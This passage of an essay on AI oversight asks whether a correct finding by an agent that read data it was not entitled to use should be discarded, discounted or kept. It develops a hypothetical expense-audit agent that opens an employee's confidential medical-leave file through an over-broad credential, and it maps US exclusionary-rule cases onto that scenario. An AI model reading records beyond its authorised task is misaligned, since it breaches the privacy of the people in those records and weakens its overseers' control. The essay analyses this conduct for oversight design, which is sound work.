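# Discard, discount or keep: how oversight should treat AI agent outputs reached through improperly used data

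## The question and the possible answers

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, querying databases and operating other software. Sometimes an agent reads data it had no right to use and then reaches a correct conclusion. Whoever oversees the agent has to decide whether to throw out that conclusion, trust it less, or use it as if nothing had happened. Courts have faced much the same decision for a century with evidence that police found through an unlawful search.

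Suppose a company's agent checks 400 expense claims against the receipts and the ledger. The agent logs in with a credential that gives it access to far more than those two sources, because nobody restricted it. While checking a claim for a restaurant dinner, the agent opens a confidential medical-leave file, sees that the employee was in hospital on that date, and correctly flags the claim as false. Nobody at the company knows whether the receipt and the ledger alone would have shown that the claim was false.

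In the United States, the law makes such a file confidential. Under *§ 825.500 Recordkeeping requirements* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, employers must keep medical certifications for family and medical leave apart from the usual personnel files. Where disability law also applies, supervisors may learn of necessary work restrictions, first-aid staff may learn of conditions that could need emergency treatment, and government investigators may see what is relevant to their inquiry. These exceptions do not cover checking expenses. However, the same rule requires employers to record the dates of leave, which may come from ordinary time records. There may therefore be a proper way to learn nearly the same fact, since a time sheet would show that the employee was on leave that evening, though not that the employee was in a hospital bed.

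AI agents commonly have access to sensitive data. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of over 1,100 full-time workers by the research firm Clutch. About 64% had tried to build an agent, and nearly all of those had succeeded. Among the builders, 49% said their agents had access to employee or HR data and 33% to financial records. Workers were reporting what their agents could open, not what the agents did open. But agents have read personal and confidential records without authority, through exposed credentials and permissive cloud settings, according to an October 2026 notice in the *Advisories* of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team.

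### Agents, oversight and improper inputs

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis of safety practice by an international group of researchers, describes agents as systems that autonomously plan and act to accomplish complex goals, with four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. Memory complicates this case because the agent can retain the contents of the medical file while it works through the remaining claims. The synthesis also recommends "least privilege", or limiting an agent to the minimum its current task requires. The company's credential breaks that principle. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns of the same fault in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI, which lists systems connected to databases that their tasks do not need. Narrower credentials would prevent many such cases, but they do not help an overseer who has already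 received the flag.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They may correct an output, halt a process, flag a case, escalate a decision, or retrain or redesign the system. The definition includes risks from a system's processes as well as its outputs, so it covers a correct output that an agent reached through improperly used data. It doesn't specify which intervention fits such a case, though correcting the output wouldn't help because the output is already right.

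An improper input is information that an agent used without authority, unlawfully, or for a purpose for which it was off limits. The most obvious case is an agent that had no authority to read the data at all, as with the medical-leave file. Having a credential that opens a file does not amount to having permission to read it.

Data can also be improper because of how someone obtained it, even if the agent had permission to read it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, a legal paper from 2026, gives the example of a developer who scrapes millions of novels to build a text generator aimed at the same readers. If that copying is not fair use, the fault occurred before any later user received the material, including users who never knew of it.

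An agent may read some data for one job but not for another. The standard example is an exam's answer key, which a grading agent needs but an agent sitting the exam must not have. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on how agents disclose information, gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. The medical-leave file also fits this description, since the company lawfully holds it to administer leave. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their instructions, draws finer distinctions, separating violations into four kinds. Two come from European data protection law: using data for an incompatible purpose, and accessing clearly more data than the task requires. The other two are acts that an instruction expressly forbids, and risky acts that nobody forbade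 but that a reasonable professional would confirm first. The last kind matters here because the company probably never thought to tell its agent to stay out of the medical files.

### Tainted is not the same as false

A tainted output is a conclusion, file or action that an improper input helped to produce. It can be hard to establish whether the input helped. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes an email agent that has to send a contract to a woman named Alice. Its context holds a trusted directory entry, along with an out-of-date memory and an untrusted note that both name other recipients. The agent may send the contract to the right address and still be sensitive to the note, because the directory entry masks the note's influence. If the entry were removed, the agent might follow the note instead. A test that checks only whether the email went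 to Alice cannot detect this sensitivity.

An agent can also read a file without using it. If the agent had flagged the dinner from the receipt alone and opened the medical file afterwards, reading the file would still be a breach, but the flag would not depend on it. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), which sets out rules for evaluating agents that build machine-learning models, requires reviewers to make these distinctions. Under its rules, an attempt that the system denied does not count as use, and a reviewer who alleges a leak must show what information became available and how it affected the result.

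The question arises even when the data is accurate. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that agents often share data that is accurate and available but inappropriate to share. Poisoned data is a separate problem. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes how hostile content can steer an agent's reasoning without an explicit instruction, because the agent has to read data to decide anything. A dishonest employee could try this by wording a receipt so that the agent checks it less carefully. The agent would have full authority to read that receipt, but its conclusion would be worthless. In the medical file example, the agent lacks that authority but its conclusion is sound. It is easy to decide to exclude a stolen record that the thief has also altered, because it is bad in both ways, but harder to decide what to do when the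 improperly used data is true.

### What the overseer can do, and what it costs

Discarding the flag means treating the claim as though the agent had never flagged it. If nothing else looks wrong, the company pays for a dinner it knows is fictitious. The company also has to decide how much to discard. The agent may have kept the medical file in memory, where it could have influenced how the agent judged the same employee's taxi receipts or prompted it to look up other people's leave. If the company discards only the flag, it may leave other affected outputs in place, but discarding all 400 results means paying for the whole job again.

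Counting the result as a failure goes further, because it lowers the agent's score as if the agent had got the claim wrong. This mostly makes sense where somebody is measuring the agent. But the score then no longer separates an agent that cannot spot a false claim from one that can but exceeds its permissions. It may also wrongly blame the agent. *Beyond a Better Score* tells reviewers to attribute a violation to the agent, the evaluator or the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions). In the expense case, much of the fault arguably lies with whoever issued the credential.

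Discounting can mean giving the output less weight. That works for a risk score that feeds into a larger judgment, but works poorly for an expense claim, which the company either pays or rejects. More often, discounting will mean using the flag only as a lead. An auditor rings the restaurant or pulls the time sheet, and decides based on what they show. This takes work, and the auditor has to ignore the hospital stay. The audit also still benefits from the breach, because without the medical file the auditor might never have picked this claim out of the 400.

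Keeping the flag has no immediate downside. The company stops a false payment, and the employee can hardly claim that the flag is wrong. But the company has now used a medical record to police expenses, and it has little reason to narrow the credential's access before next month's batch.

### Reasons for excluding a correct result

People who want to exclude a tainted output can have quite different reasons, and in the expense case these pull apart.

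One reason against using the output is that it may be unreliable. This is a strong reason when the data has been poisoned but a weak one here, because a hospital record is better evidence of where someone was than most documents an expenses department handles.

A second reason concerns measurement. Suppose the company was running the 400 claims as a trial, to learn how well the agent detects fraud from receipts and a ledger. The flag is still true, but it no longer counts as evidence of that ability, just as a perfect exam mark reveals little about a student who had the answer key. To guard against this problem, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) ran the agent's internet traffic through a proxy that blocked every known source of contamination, then had a judge check the full record of the run for any source the agent had reached that the blocklist missed. This reason justifies voiding the score,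 but it doesn't give the company grounds for paying the claim.

Deterrence is the reason lawyers cite most. *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, an encyclopedia entry by Lehman and Phelps, says the primary purpose of the court doctrine of that name is to deter law enforcement. If a breach yields nothing usable, the motive for it goes away. For agents, it is less clear whom the loss should deter. It could be the agent itself (through training), its developer, or the company that left the credential open, and a rule that deters one may not deter the others.

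One can also object to exploiting the breach regardless of the effect on future conduct. The company owed its employee confidentiality, failed to provide it, and now stands to save money as a result. On this view, an overseer should not profit from a wrong that their own organisation is responsible for.

Last, the person whose data the agent used may deserve a remedy, but exclusion is an odd way to provide one. It gives this employee the money for a dinner that never took place, and it does nothing for a colleague who made honest claims and whose medical file the agent also opened. An apology, a notice of the breach or compensation would serve both of them better.

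What would settle the matter depends on the overseer's reason for concern. If the only concern is reliability, the overseer can use the flag once the restaurant confirms that the dinner never took place. An overseer concerned about deterrence or profit may not accept that confirmation, because the company would not have called the restaurant without the medical file.

### How far evidence law carries over

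Evidence law is a useful comparison because courts have had to decide, publicly and with reasons, what to do with true information obtained through wrongdoing. One rule, as summarised in the Alameda County District Attorney's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, is that later evidence can be used once its link to the misconduct has weakened enough. The comparison may fail in several ways. A criminal defendant has rights at stake and an agent has none, although the employee does. A company can rerun its agent without the medical file, whereas a court cannot rerun an investigation without the search. A developer can also retrain an agent directly, while a police force has to rely on incentives and instruction.

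Legal writers have begun to borrow the doctrine anyway. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes that when a model's training fails the fair-use test, the model's outputs should be presumed tainted, along with any later models trained on them. Downstream developers could rebut the presumption by showing independent creation, by retraining to cure the fault, or by otherwise establishing a clean lineage.

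Being able to run the agent again is an advantage, but a single repeat can't settle whether the file affected the outcome. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) treats this as a question of statistical independence, namely whether the agent's outcome Y still depends on a hidden, unauthorised reason H, given the inputs it was allowed to use. Any single observed run could have come from an agent whose outcome depends on H or from one whose outcome ignores it. The evidence therefore has to come from many runs, and even then it is only probabilistic. If the company's agent flagged the dinner in nine runs out of ten with the medical file and in one out of ten without it, the file very likely caused most of the flags. If the rates were about equal, the file probably had little effect.

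### What different kinds of evidence can show

Court decisions record which distinctions judges found workable over many disputes, and the reasons they gave. They are poor evidence of whether exclusion had the effects judges hoped for. Field studies of police conduct address that question directly, but officers have careers and supervisors, which agents lack, so the findings may not apply to agents. Psychological experiments test whether people can disregard a fact they have seen, as the auditor with the time sheet must. Training experiments show how a model changes when researchers penalise a behaviour or reward its disclosure. Technical tests can measure how reliably logs, labels and repeated runs identify the inputs that affected an output. Incident records show what overseers did with tainted results, but seldom whether another choice would have worked better. Regulators' orders to destroy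 models built from unlawful data show what discarding involves when the tainted output is an entire product rather than one line in an expenses report.

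## Court decisions on evidence that derives from an unlawful search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally cannot use evidence at a criminal trial if police obtained it by violating that ban. The Supreme Court applied the rule to federal trials in *Weeks v. United States* (1914) and to state trials in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961).

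The rule would achieve little if it covered only what police seized in the unlawful search. Officers who had illegally read a diary could not show it to a jury, but they could go to an address written in it and use what they found there as evidence. Between 1920 and 1963 the Court extended the rule to such derivative evidence, and in the same opinions it began to define exceptions.

### Following up what an unlawful search revealed

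The extension began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). In February 1919, federal officers arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father. While they were in custody, other officials took every book and paper from the office of the family's lumber company without authority. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but officials had already copied them and drafted a new indictment based on them. Prosecutors then subpoenaed the originals. When the company refused to hand them over, the court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick Silverthorne jailed until he complied.

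The government argued that the Constitution protected the owners' physical possession of the papers but did not stop officials from using what they had learned from them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that on this view the law would merely require "two steps" instead of one. He wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way should "not be used at all". He added that the facts did not become "sacred and inaccessible", so the government could still prove them if it learned of them from an independent source.

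In the expense case, the company would be taking Holmes's two steps if it deleted the medical file from the agent's memory, withdrew the flag, and then asked payroll for that one employee's time sheet for that one evening, since it would be asking only because of the file. Holmes also stressed that the government had planned or at least ratified the seizure, so the Court was not dealing with knowledge that came from a stranger's wrongdoing. A company that issued the credential and then acts on the flag would struggle to argue that the wrongdoing was a stranger's.

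Justice Felix Frankfurter coined the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1939), which concerned a wiretapping statute rather than the Fourth Amendment. The Court had already overturned the defendants' fraud convictions because prosecutors relied on illegally tapped telephone calls. At the retrial, the judge refused to let the defence ask how prosecutors had used the calls, and an appeals court agreed, reasoning that the statute barred only the conversations themselves. Frankfurter thought that banning direct use of the calls while allowing every indirect use would encourage the methods that Congress had outlawed.

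He also saw that the principle could be applied too broadly. With sophisticated argument, a lawyer might trace a causal connection between the wiretap and the government's proof, but that connection could still have become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint". Under the order of proof he set out, the accused must first prove that the illegal wiretap took place, and may then try to show that a substantial part of the case came from it. The government can answer by convincing the judge that its proof had an independent origin.

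In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court excluded some of the evidence that a violation had brought to light, but not all of it. In June 1959, narcotics agents in San Francisco arrested a man who said he had bought heroin from "Blackie Toy", the owner of a laundry on Leavenworth Street. Agents broke into a laundry on that street, chased its owner, James Wah Toy, into the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping, and handcuffed him. Toy denied selling narcotics but said he knew a man called Johnny who did, and he described Johnny's house. The agents found Johnny Yee there. He handed over almost an ounce of heroin and said that Toy and another man had brought it to him. Toy identified the other man as Wong Sun, whom the agents also arrested. Wong Sun was soon released without bail. A few days later he returned voluntarily and confessed, but he refused to sign the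 confession.

The Court held that Toy's arrest was unlawful, so prosecutors could not use his bedroom statements or the heroin against him. The prosecutor had admitted that the agents would not have found the heroin without Toy's help. But the Court allowed Wong Sun's confession, even though his arrest also lacked proper grounds and he would hardly have come back to confess without the arrest. The Court rejected a pure "but-for" test, which excludes anything that police would not have found without the violation and would therefore have excluded the confession. It instead asked whether the agents had obtained the evidence "by exploitation of that illegality" or by means "sufficiently distinguishable to be purged of the primary taint". That wording gives judges a lot of discretion, and the later cases on attenuation are largely attempts to make it more definite.

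The Court also held that prosecutors could not use the heroin against Toy but could use it against Wong Sun, because seizing it from Yee had invaded no right of Wong Sun's. Suppose the medical file in the expense case names a colleague as a visitor at the bedside that evening, and the colleague has also claimed for the same dinner. Under the reasoning in *Wong Sun*, the patient could object to the company's use of the file but the colleague could not. The company would pay the patient's false claim and refuse the colleague's, even though the same page shows that both are false. That result makes sense if the aim is to protect the person whose confidence the company broke, but much less sense if the aim is to stop the company from gaining by the breach.

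### Independent source

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016) groups three exceptions that depend on the causal link between the violation and the evidence: independent source, inevitable discovery and attenuation. A court can admit the evidence if any one of them applies. Other exceptions depend on whether the officers were at fault.

Under the independent source doctrine, courts ask whether the police in fact also obtained the evidence by a lawful route that the violation did not influence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988). In April 1983, federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive two vehicles into a warehouse in South Boston and out again. Agents later stopped the vehicles lawfully and found marijuana in both. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw many burlap-wrapped bales,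 and left without touching them. About eight hours later, they had a warrant. Their application had not mentioned the break-in or anything they saw during it. They went back in and seized 270 bales of marijuana and notebooks listing customers.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for four of the seven justices who took part, held that the bales could be admissible even though the agents had first seen them illegally. But the warrant had to be "genuinely independent" of the break-in. It would not be if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek it, or if information from the break-in had reached the magistrate and affected the decision to issue it. The trial court had found that the warrant application left out the break-in, but had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had never gone inside. The Supreme Court sent the case back to decide that question.

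Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this was too easy for the police. The same team had carried out both searches, and before the break-in they had not started on a warrant application or even discussed one. He argued that any officer can leave an illegal entry out of an application, and that the agents' own testimony was the only direct evidence of what they had intended. He wanted proof from facts that a court could check. Scalia replied that judges need not believe implausible assurances.

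Marshall and Scalia also disagreed about which hypothetical matters. Marshall asked whether the agents would have returned with a warrant if they had broken in and found nothing. Scalia considered that irrelevant, because the agents did find something. He asked whether they would have sought a warrant if they had never broken in.

Now suppose a separate program checks expense claims against the company's card records. The day before the agent opened the medical file, this program flagged the claim because the restaurant charge was missing from those records. The company therefore learned that the claim was suspect independently of the file, and under *Murray* it could act on the card-record flag and ignore the agent's.

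The order of events matters. If the company runs the card check on one claim because it has read the agent's flag, the result would fail even if the program never touches medical data. The same problem arises if an auditor calls the restaurant after seeing the flag, but not if the auditor calls about every dinner over a set amount or about a random sample drawn before the agent started work.

Marshall's objection applies to the cases in between. The company may say that it always meant to compare all 400 claims with the card records but had not yet done so. Scalia would let an overseer accept this if it were believable, but Marshall would require something like a job already in the queue. I think Marshall's stance suits agents better, because a company can create a queue entry with almost no effort, so the lack of one is some evidence that it had no such plan.

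### Inevitable discovery

The inevitable discovery exception allows courts to admit unlawfully obtained evidence if someone would have obtained it lawfully anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the exception in *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a murder case where police had violated the defendant's right to a lawyer, not the rules on searches.

Pamela Powers, aged ten, disappeared from a YMCA building in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. Robert Williams surrendered in Davenport, 160 miles to the east, and police told his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. But on the way, a detective talked to Williams about the coming snow and said the girl's parents were entitled to a Christian burial for her. Williams then led police to her body. The Court held that the detective had violated Williams's right to counsel, and Iowa had to try him again. At the second trial, prosecutors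 did not use his statements or mention that he had led police to the body, but they used the body, the clothing and the medical tests as evidence.

They could do so because a search was under way at the same time. About 200 volunteers were moving west in teams, told to check roads, ditches, culverts and abandoned farm buildings. The official in charge had divided the maps of two counties into grids. He called off the search at 3 p.m., after hearing that Williams was cooperating. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay next to a culvert in a third county. The official had a map of that county but had not yet marked it. He testified that he would have continued the search, and a witness estimated that the teams would have needed another three to five hours. The cold would also have preserved the body in the meantime, so the tests would have given essentially the same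 results.

Chief Justice Warren Burger held that prosecutors must prove inevitable discovery by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they must show that the evidence would more likely than not have been found anyway. He reasoned that exclusion should keep the police from benefiting from breaking the law, but should leave them in "the same, not a worse, position" that they would have been in had they obeyed it. If the volunteers would have found the body anyway, excluding it would leave the police worse off.

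Williams argued that this reasoning did not fit the right to counsel, which protects the fairness of the trial and should not be weighed against the loss of evidence. Burger answered that a lawyer's presence in the police car would not have affected the reliability of the body as evidence. Justice William Brennan accepted the exception but dissented on the standard of proof. He wanted "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, because inevitable discovery, unlike an independent source, is a hypothesis about something that did not happen. The majority thought the ordinary standard was enough because the inquiry concerned "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment". The record in *Nix* only partly fits that description. The marked maps and the search instructions existed before Williams spoke, but the claim that the search would have continued into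 the third county rested largely on later testimony, which Williams called a rationalisation after the fact.

In the expense case, suppose nobody else had noticed the false claim, but the company's monthly reconciliation of all claims with card statements was due in a week. The company would still have to show that the reconciliation would have caught this claim. If the employee said the dinner was paid in cash, a card statement would not show whether the claim was false. If past reconciliations caught about 60% of false claims like this one, the company would meet Burger's standard but probably not Brennan's.

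The same-position argument also depends on timing. If the company pays claims on Friday and reconciles them the following Wednesday, without the breach it would have paid for the dinner and had to recover the money. If the argument is applied strictly, the company could not use the discovery until Wednesday.

Burger's argument is in some tension with the last line of Holmes's opinion, which says the lumber company's rights needed protection "even if the same result might have been achieved in a lawful way". The easiest way to reconcile them is to distinguish what the authorities could have done from what they would have done. The Justice Department could have sought the lumber company's papers lawfully, just as the expense company could have looked at the time sheet. But if nobody was going to look at the time sheet, discovery was not inevitable. Without that distinction, the exception would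 cover almost any breach, since a determined investigator can usually think of a lawful route afterwards.

### Attenuation

Under the attenuation doctrine, courts can admit evidence even if the police would never have found it without the violation. The doctrine applies when the link between the violation and the evidence is so remote, or so interrupted by other events, that excluding the evidence would no longer serve the interest protected by the right that the police violated.

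In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court named the factors that courts still use. Without a warrant or probable cause, Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's apartment, searched it and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. At the police station they read him the *Miranda* warnings, which tell suspects that they may stay silent and have a lawyer. Brown made one incriminating statement within two hours of his arrest and another early the next morning. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the warnings had broken the causal chain between the illegal arrest and the statements.

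The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if warnings were a "cure-all", police could arrest anyone they liked, read out the warnings, and use whatever the person said. But it also rejected a but-for rule. Besides the warnings, courts should consider how much time passed between the arrest and the confession, whether anything significant happened in between, and, particularly, the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct. The prosecution has to show that the statement is admissible, and in Brown's case it had not done so.

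Suppose a manager calls in the employee from the expense case an hour after the flag and asks how anyone could be at a restaurant while in a hospital bed. If the employee admits the truth, the admission looks much like Toy's statements or Brown's, because it came quickly, under pressure, and in direct response to the improper input. If the company instead waits three weeks and sends a neutral letter asking whether any recent claims need correcting, and the employee withdraws the claim a few days later, the case is closer to Wong Sun's return to the narcotics office. The company would not have written without the flag, so the admission still depends on the breach, but the employee had time and a real choice. Adding a standard notice to the first interview, or a box for a manager to tick, would not make an admission there equivalent to the later one.

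*Strieff* extended the doctrine. After South Salt Lake City police received an anonymous tip about drug dealing at a house, Detective Douglas Fackrell watched it on and off for about a week. He stopped Edward Strieff, who was walking away from the house, and asked for his identification. The state conceded that Fackrell lacked enough suspicion for the stop. A dispatcher reported an outstanding warrant for a traffic violation, so Fackrell arrested Strieff, searched him and found methamphetamine.

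The Utah Supreme Court excluded the drugs. It held that only a voluntary act by the defendant, such as confessing or consenting to a search, could break the link between the stop and the evidence, and that discovering a warrant did not qualify. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the discovery of the drugs only minutes after the stop favoured exclusion. But the warrant was valid, predated the investigation and was unconnected to the stop, and once Fackrell knew of it he was obliged to make the arrest. Thomas also regarded Fackrell as "at most negligent" and saw no sign of a wider pattern of police misconduct.

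The dissenters argued that the warrant did not break the link between the unlawful stop and the evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Fackrell found the warrant because he stopped Strieff and then looked for one. Utah's database held more than 180,000 misdemeanour warrants, and in Ferguson, Missouri, a town of 21,000, 16,000 people had warrants outstanding. Justice Elena Kagan applied a rule from accident law, that an event breaks the chain of causation only if nobody could have foreseen it. She argued that finding a warrant was foreseeable because the department's officers routinely checked for warrants and knew they would regularly find them.

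A comparable expense case might involve an audit hold. While reading the employee's personnel record, the agent finds a hold that auditors placed last year, which requires staff to check original receipts before paying. Staff check the receipts and discover the false claim. The hold is genuine, predates the breach and leaves staff no choice, so Thomas's reasoning favours keeping the result if the company was merely careless. The Utah court would discard it because the employee did nothing voluntary.

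Kagan's argument is the better guide when an AI agent does the searching. If one employee in five has a hold, an agent that opens 400 employees' records will find about 80 holds. Any one of these discoveries may look like a coincidence, but finding about 80 is a predictable result of the unauthorised access. Even Thomas said that evidence of a dragnet search could change the outcome.

### The redaction test for warrants

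Courts use a different method when a warrant application includes tainted information. Michigan State University's *Weeks v. United States (1914)*, a page in an open textbook, gives the example of officers who unlawfully scan a house with a thermal imager and then cite the results when they apply to search it. The judge strikes the tainted statements rather than throwing out the whole application, and asks whether the rest would have shown probable cause.

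In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court held that courts should strike from a warrant application any statement that an officer knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, and then decide whether the rest shows probable cause. The Court applied the same method in *United States v. Karo* (1984) to information that was accurate but improperly obtained. Drug agents had tracked a can of ether with a hidden radio beeper and kept monitoring the beeper inside a private house without a warrant. The Court struck those readings from the warrant application, decided that the rest showed probable cause, and allowed the evidence.

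An overseer can treat an agent's report in the same way. Suppose the agent gives three reasons for flagging the dinner: the receipt is not itemised, the restaurant is closed on Mondays, and the employee was in hospital. The overseer strikes the hospital stay and asks whether the other reasons would normally be enough to refuse a claim. This only works if the company set its standard for refusing claims before the case arose. Otherwise, people who already know the claim is false will tend to find the remaining reasons sufficient.

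The overseer also has to check where the remaining reasons came from. If the agent looked up the restaurant's opening hours only after it read the medical file, that reason is derivative evidence and should be discarded too. The reasons in a report may also not be the ones that affected the agent's conclusion, so re-running the agent without the file is a more direct check.

Redaction and *Murray* can lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose the agent had the receipt and the opening hours from the start, and together they met the company's standard for refusing a claim. The agent still approved the claim on its first look and went back to it only after reading the medical file. The report passes the redaction test because the remaining reasons are sufficient, but it fails under *Murray* because the file prompted the second look.

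### Where the tests disagree

The table shows whether each test would let the company keep the finding that the claim is false, in four versions of the case.

| What else happened | Independent source | Inevitable discovery | Attenuation | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another checker had already flagged the claim from card records | Yes | Yes, if staff would have acted on that flag | Not needed | Yes, if the card mismatch is enough to refuse a claim |
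| A scheduled reconciliation would have caught it next week | No, because it had not happened yet | Yes, if it would more likely than not have caught this claim | No | No, unless the report has other good reasons |
| The employee admits it when asked | No, because the flag prompted the question | No, unless someone was going to ask anyway | Depends on the delay, the pressure and the company's fault | Only if attenuation has already cleared the admission |
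| An older audit hold leads to a receipt check | No, because the breach revealed the hold | Yes, if staff would have seen the hold before paying | Yes for the *Strieff* majority, no for the dissenters | Only if attenuation has already cleared the hold |

Burger's baseline in *Nix* is that the police should end up neither worse nor better off than if they had obeyed the law. The most fundamental difference among the three causal exceptions is that independent source and inevitable discovery are consistent with this baseline and attenuation is not. Without the illegal stop, Fackrell would not have found the drugs on Strieff that day, so admitting them left prosecutors better off. The same is true of Wong Sun's confession. A court can defend the result by saying that exclusion would deter too little misconduct to justify the harm it does, but that is a separate argument that depends on facts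 about deterrence. An overseer who accepts only the same-position argument should not keep a result on grounds of attenuation.

The disagreement over the standard of proof is smaller, but it would probably affect more cases. Companies have many routine checks that might have caught an error. Under a more-likely-than-not standard and a generous view of those checks, a company could excuse a large share of its agent's breaches. Brennan's higher standard would limit the exception to checks with a good record of catching the same kind of error.

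### The facts an overseer needs on record

The most useful record is a timed log of which files the agent opened and when it reached each conclusion. Without it, the overseer can't tell whether the agent flagged the dinner before or after it read the medical file, and so can't apply any of the tests. For a claim of independent source, the overseer also needs to know what the other checker had access to, when it ran, and who or what started it. The last item is easy to overlook, but it mattered in *Murray*, where the warrant application used nothing from the unlawful entry but the lower court had not determined why the federal agents decided to apply.

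To apply inevitable discovery, the overseer needs records from before the breach that show the reconciliation's schedule, the claims it covered, and how often it had caught similar errors. To assess attenuation, the overseer needs the wording and date of any question asked of the employee, and some evidence of whether the company knew about the open credential. For redaction, the overseer needs the agent's reasons, the source of each, and the company's usual standard for refusing a claim. If several people's data is involved, the overseer should also record whose file supplied each fact, because under the reasoning in *Wong Sun* the answer can differ from person to person.

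Oversight also needs a rule for who loses when a record is missing. In *Nardone*, Frankfurter required the accused to prove the wiretap before getting a chance to trace its effects. An employee could seldom do either, because the company holds all the logs and the employee may never learn that the agent opened the file. It makes more sense to follow *Brown* and *Nix*, where the side that broke the rules had to justify using the evidence. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Nix* but not with Burger's opinion, reasoned that the prosecution should bear the risk of uncertainty about what would have happened, because the violation created that uncertainty. Under that rule, a company that cannot show when or why its card check ran would have to treat the check as tainted.

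## Court rules that turn on fault, on use and on weighing

American judges may still admit evidence that fails every causal test if the officers were not seriously at fault, if the prosecution wants it only for a narrow purpose, or if the search violated someone else's rights and not the defendant's. They are much stricter about testimony the government compelled. Judges in Canada and much of Europe weigh such considerations together, and some can choose a milder remedy than exclusion.

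### Honest mistakes

The good-faith exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984). In 1981, police in Burbank, California, watched several houses after an informant of unproven reliability told them about drug dealing. An experienced narcotics officer used the results to apply for a warrant, several prosecutors reviewed the application, and a judge issued the warrant. The searches turned up large quantities of drugs. Lower courts later held that the application had not shown probable cause, and they suppressed much of the evidence even though the trial judge did not doubt that the officer had acted in good faith.

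The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Byron White reasoned that the constitutional wrong is complete once the search is over, so using the results in court is not a further wrong. Exclusion therefore has to be justified by its effects on future conduct, and White saw no such justification here. Once the officer had taken his evidence to a judge, there was "literally nothing more the policeman can do" to comply with the law, so penalising him for the judge's error would not make officers more careful.

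White set four limits. Judges still exclude the evidence if the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the issuing judge, if that judge approved the warrant without independent review, if the application offered so little evidence that no officer could reasonably have thought it justified a warrant, or if the warrant plainly failed to specify what police could search or seize.

The equivalent for an agent is to keep a result if the agent relied on a valid-looking permission from an independent reviewer. Suppose the company's privacy officer had studied the expense project and approved access to leave records in writing, and a lawyer later found the approval unlawful. Under *Leon*, the company could keep the flags from before the lawyer's finding. In the actual case, nobody had approved the access, and the credential just happened to open the file.

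In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to a mistake by the police themselves. When Bennie Dean Herring visited a sheriff's department in Alabama, an investigator who knew him had a clerk call the neighbouring county, whose computer showed a warrant for his arrest. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck. Within about fifteen minutes, the other county called back to say the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier and nobody had updated the database.

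The Court admitted the drugs and the gun by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that exclusion is for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence, so an isolated clerical error did not qualify. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, pointed out that the law routinely holds people liable for carelessness to encourage them to take care, and saw no reason to treat police record-keepers differently. She also doubted that a poor defendant could find out whether a department's errors were recurring.

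An overseer following *Herring* would keep the flag if an administrator had forgotten just once to remove a permission. The overseer would discard it if the company gave every agent an unrestricted credential because that was quicker, since that negligence is systemic. Ginsburg's practical objection is stronger here, because an employee knows even less about a company's credentials than a defendant knows about a sheriff's database.

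*Davis v. United States* (2011) completed the shift. Police in Alabama searched a car after arresting its occupants and found a revolver in Willie Davis's jacket. Binding decisions of the regional appeals court allowed such searches, but the Supreme Court narrowed the rule while Davis's appeal was pending. Justice Samuel Alito held that officers who follow binding precedent are not culpable, so the revolver remained admissible. He said that the cases since *Leon* reserved exclusion for violations deliberate enough to deter and culpable enough to justify losing the evidence. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that an officer who makes a reasonable mistake about an unsettled point of law is no more culpable than one who follows a precedent that a court later overrules. He feared that most unlawful searches would have no remedy if culpability were the test.

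*Davis* carries over easily in its treatment of time. An overseer should judge an agent's reading of a file by the access policy in force when the agent read it, so that a company can tighten its policy without throwing out last year's audits.

### A breach without a remedy

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how far courts now separate the question of breach from the question of remedy. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for phones near the scene. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine of them, then the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data because the police had acted in good faith.

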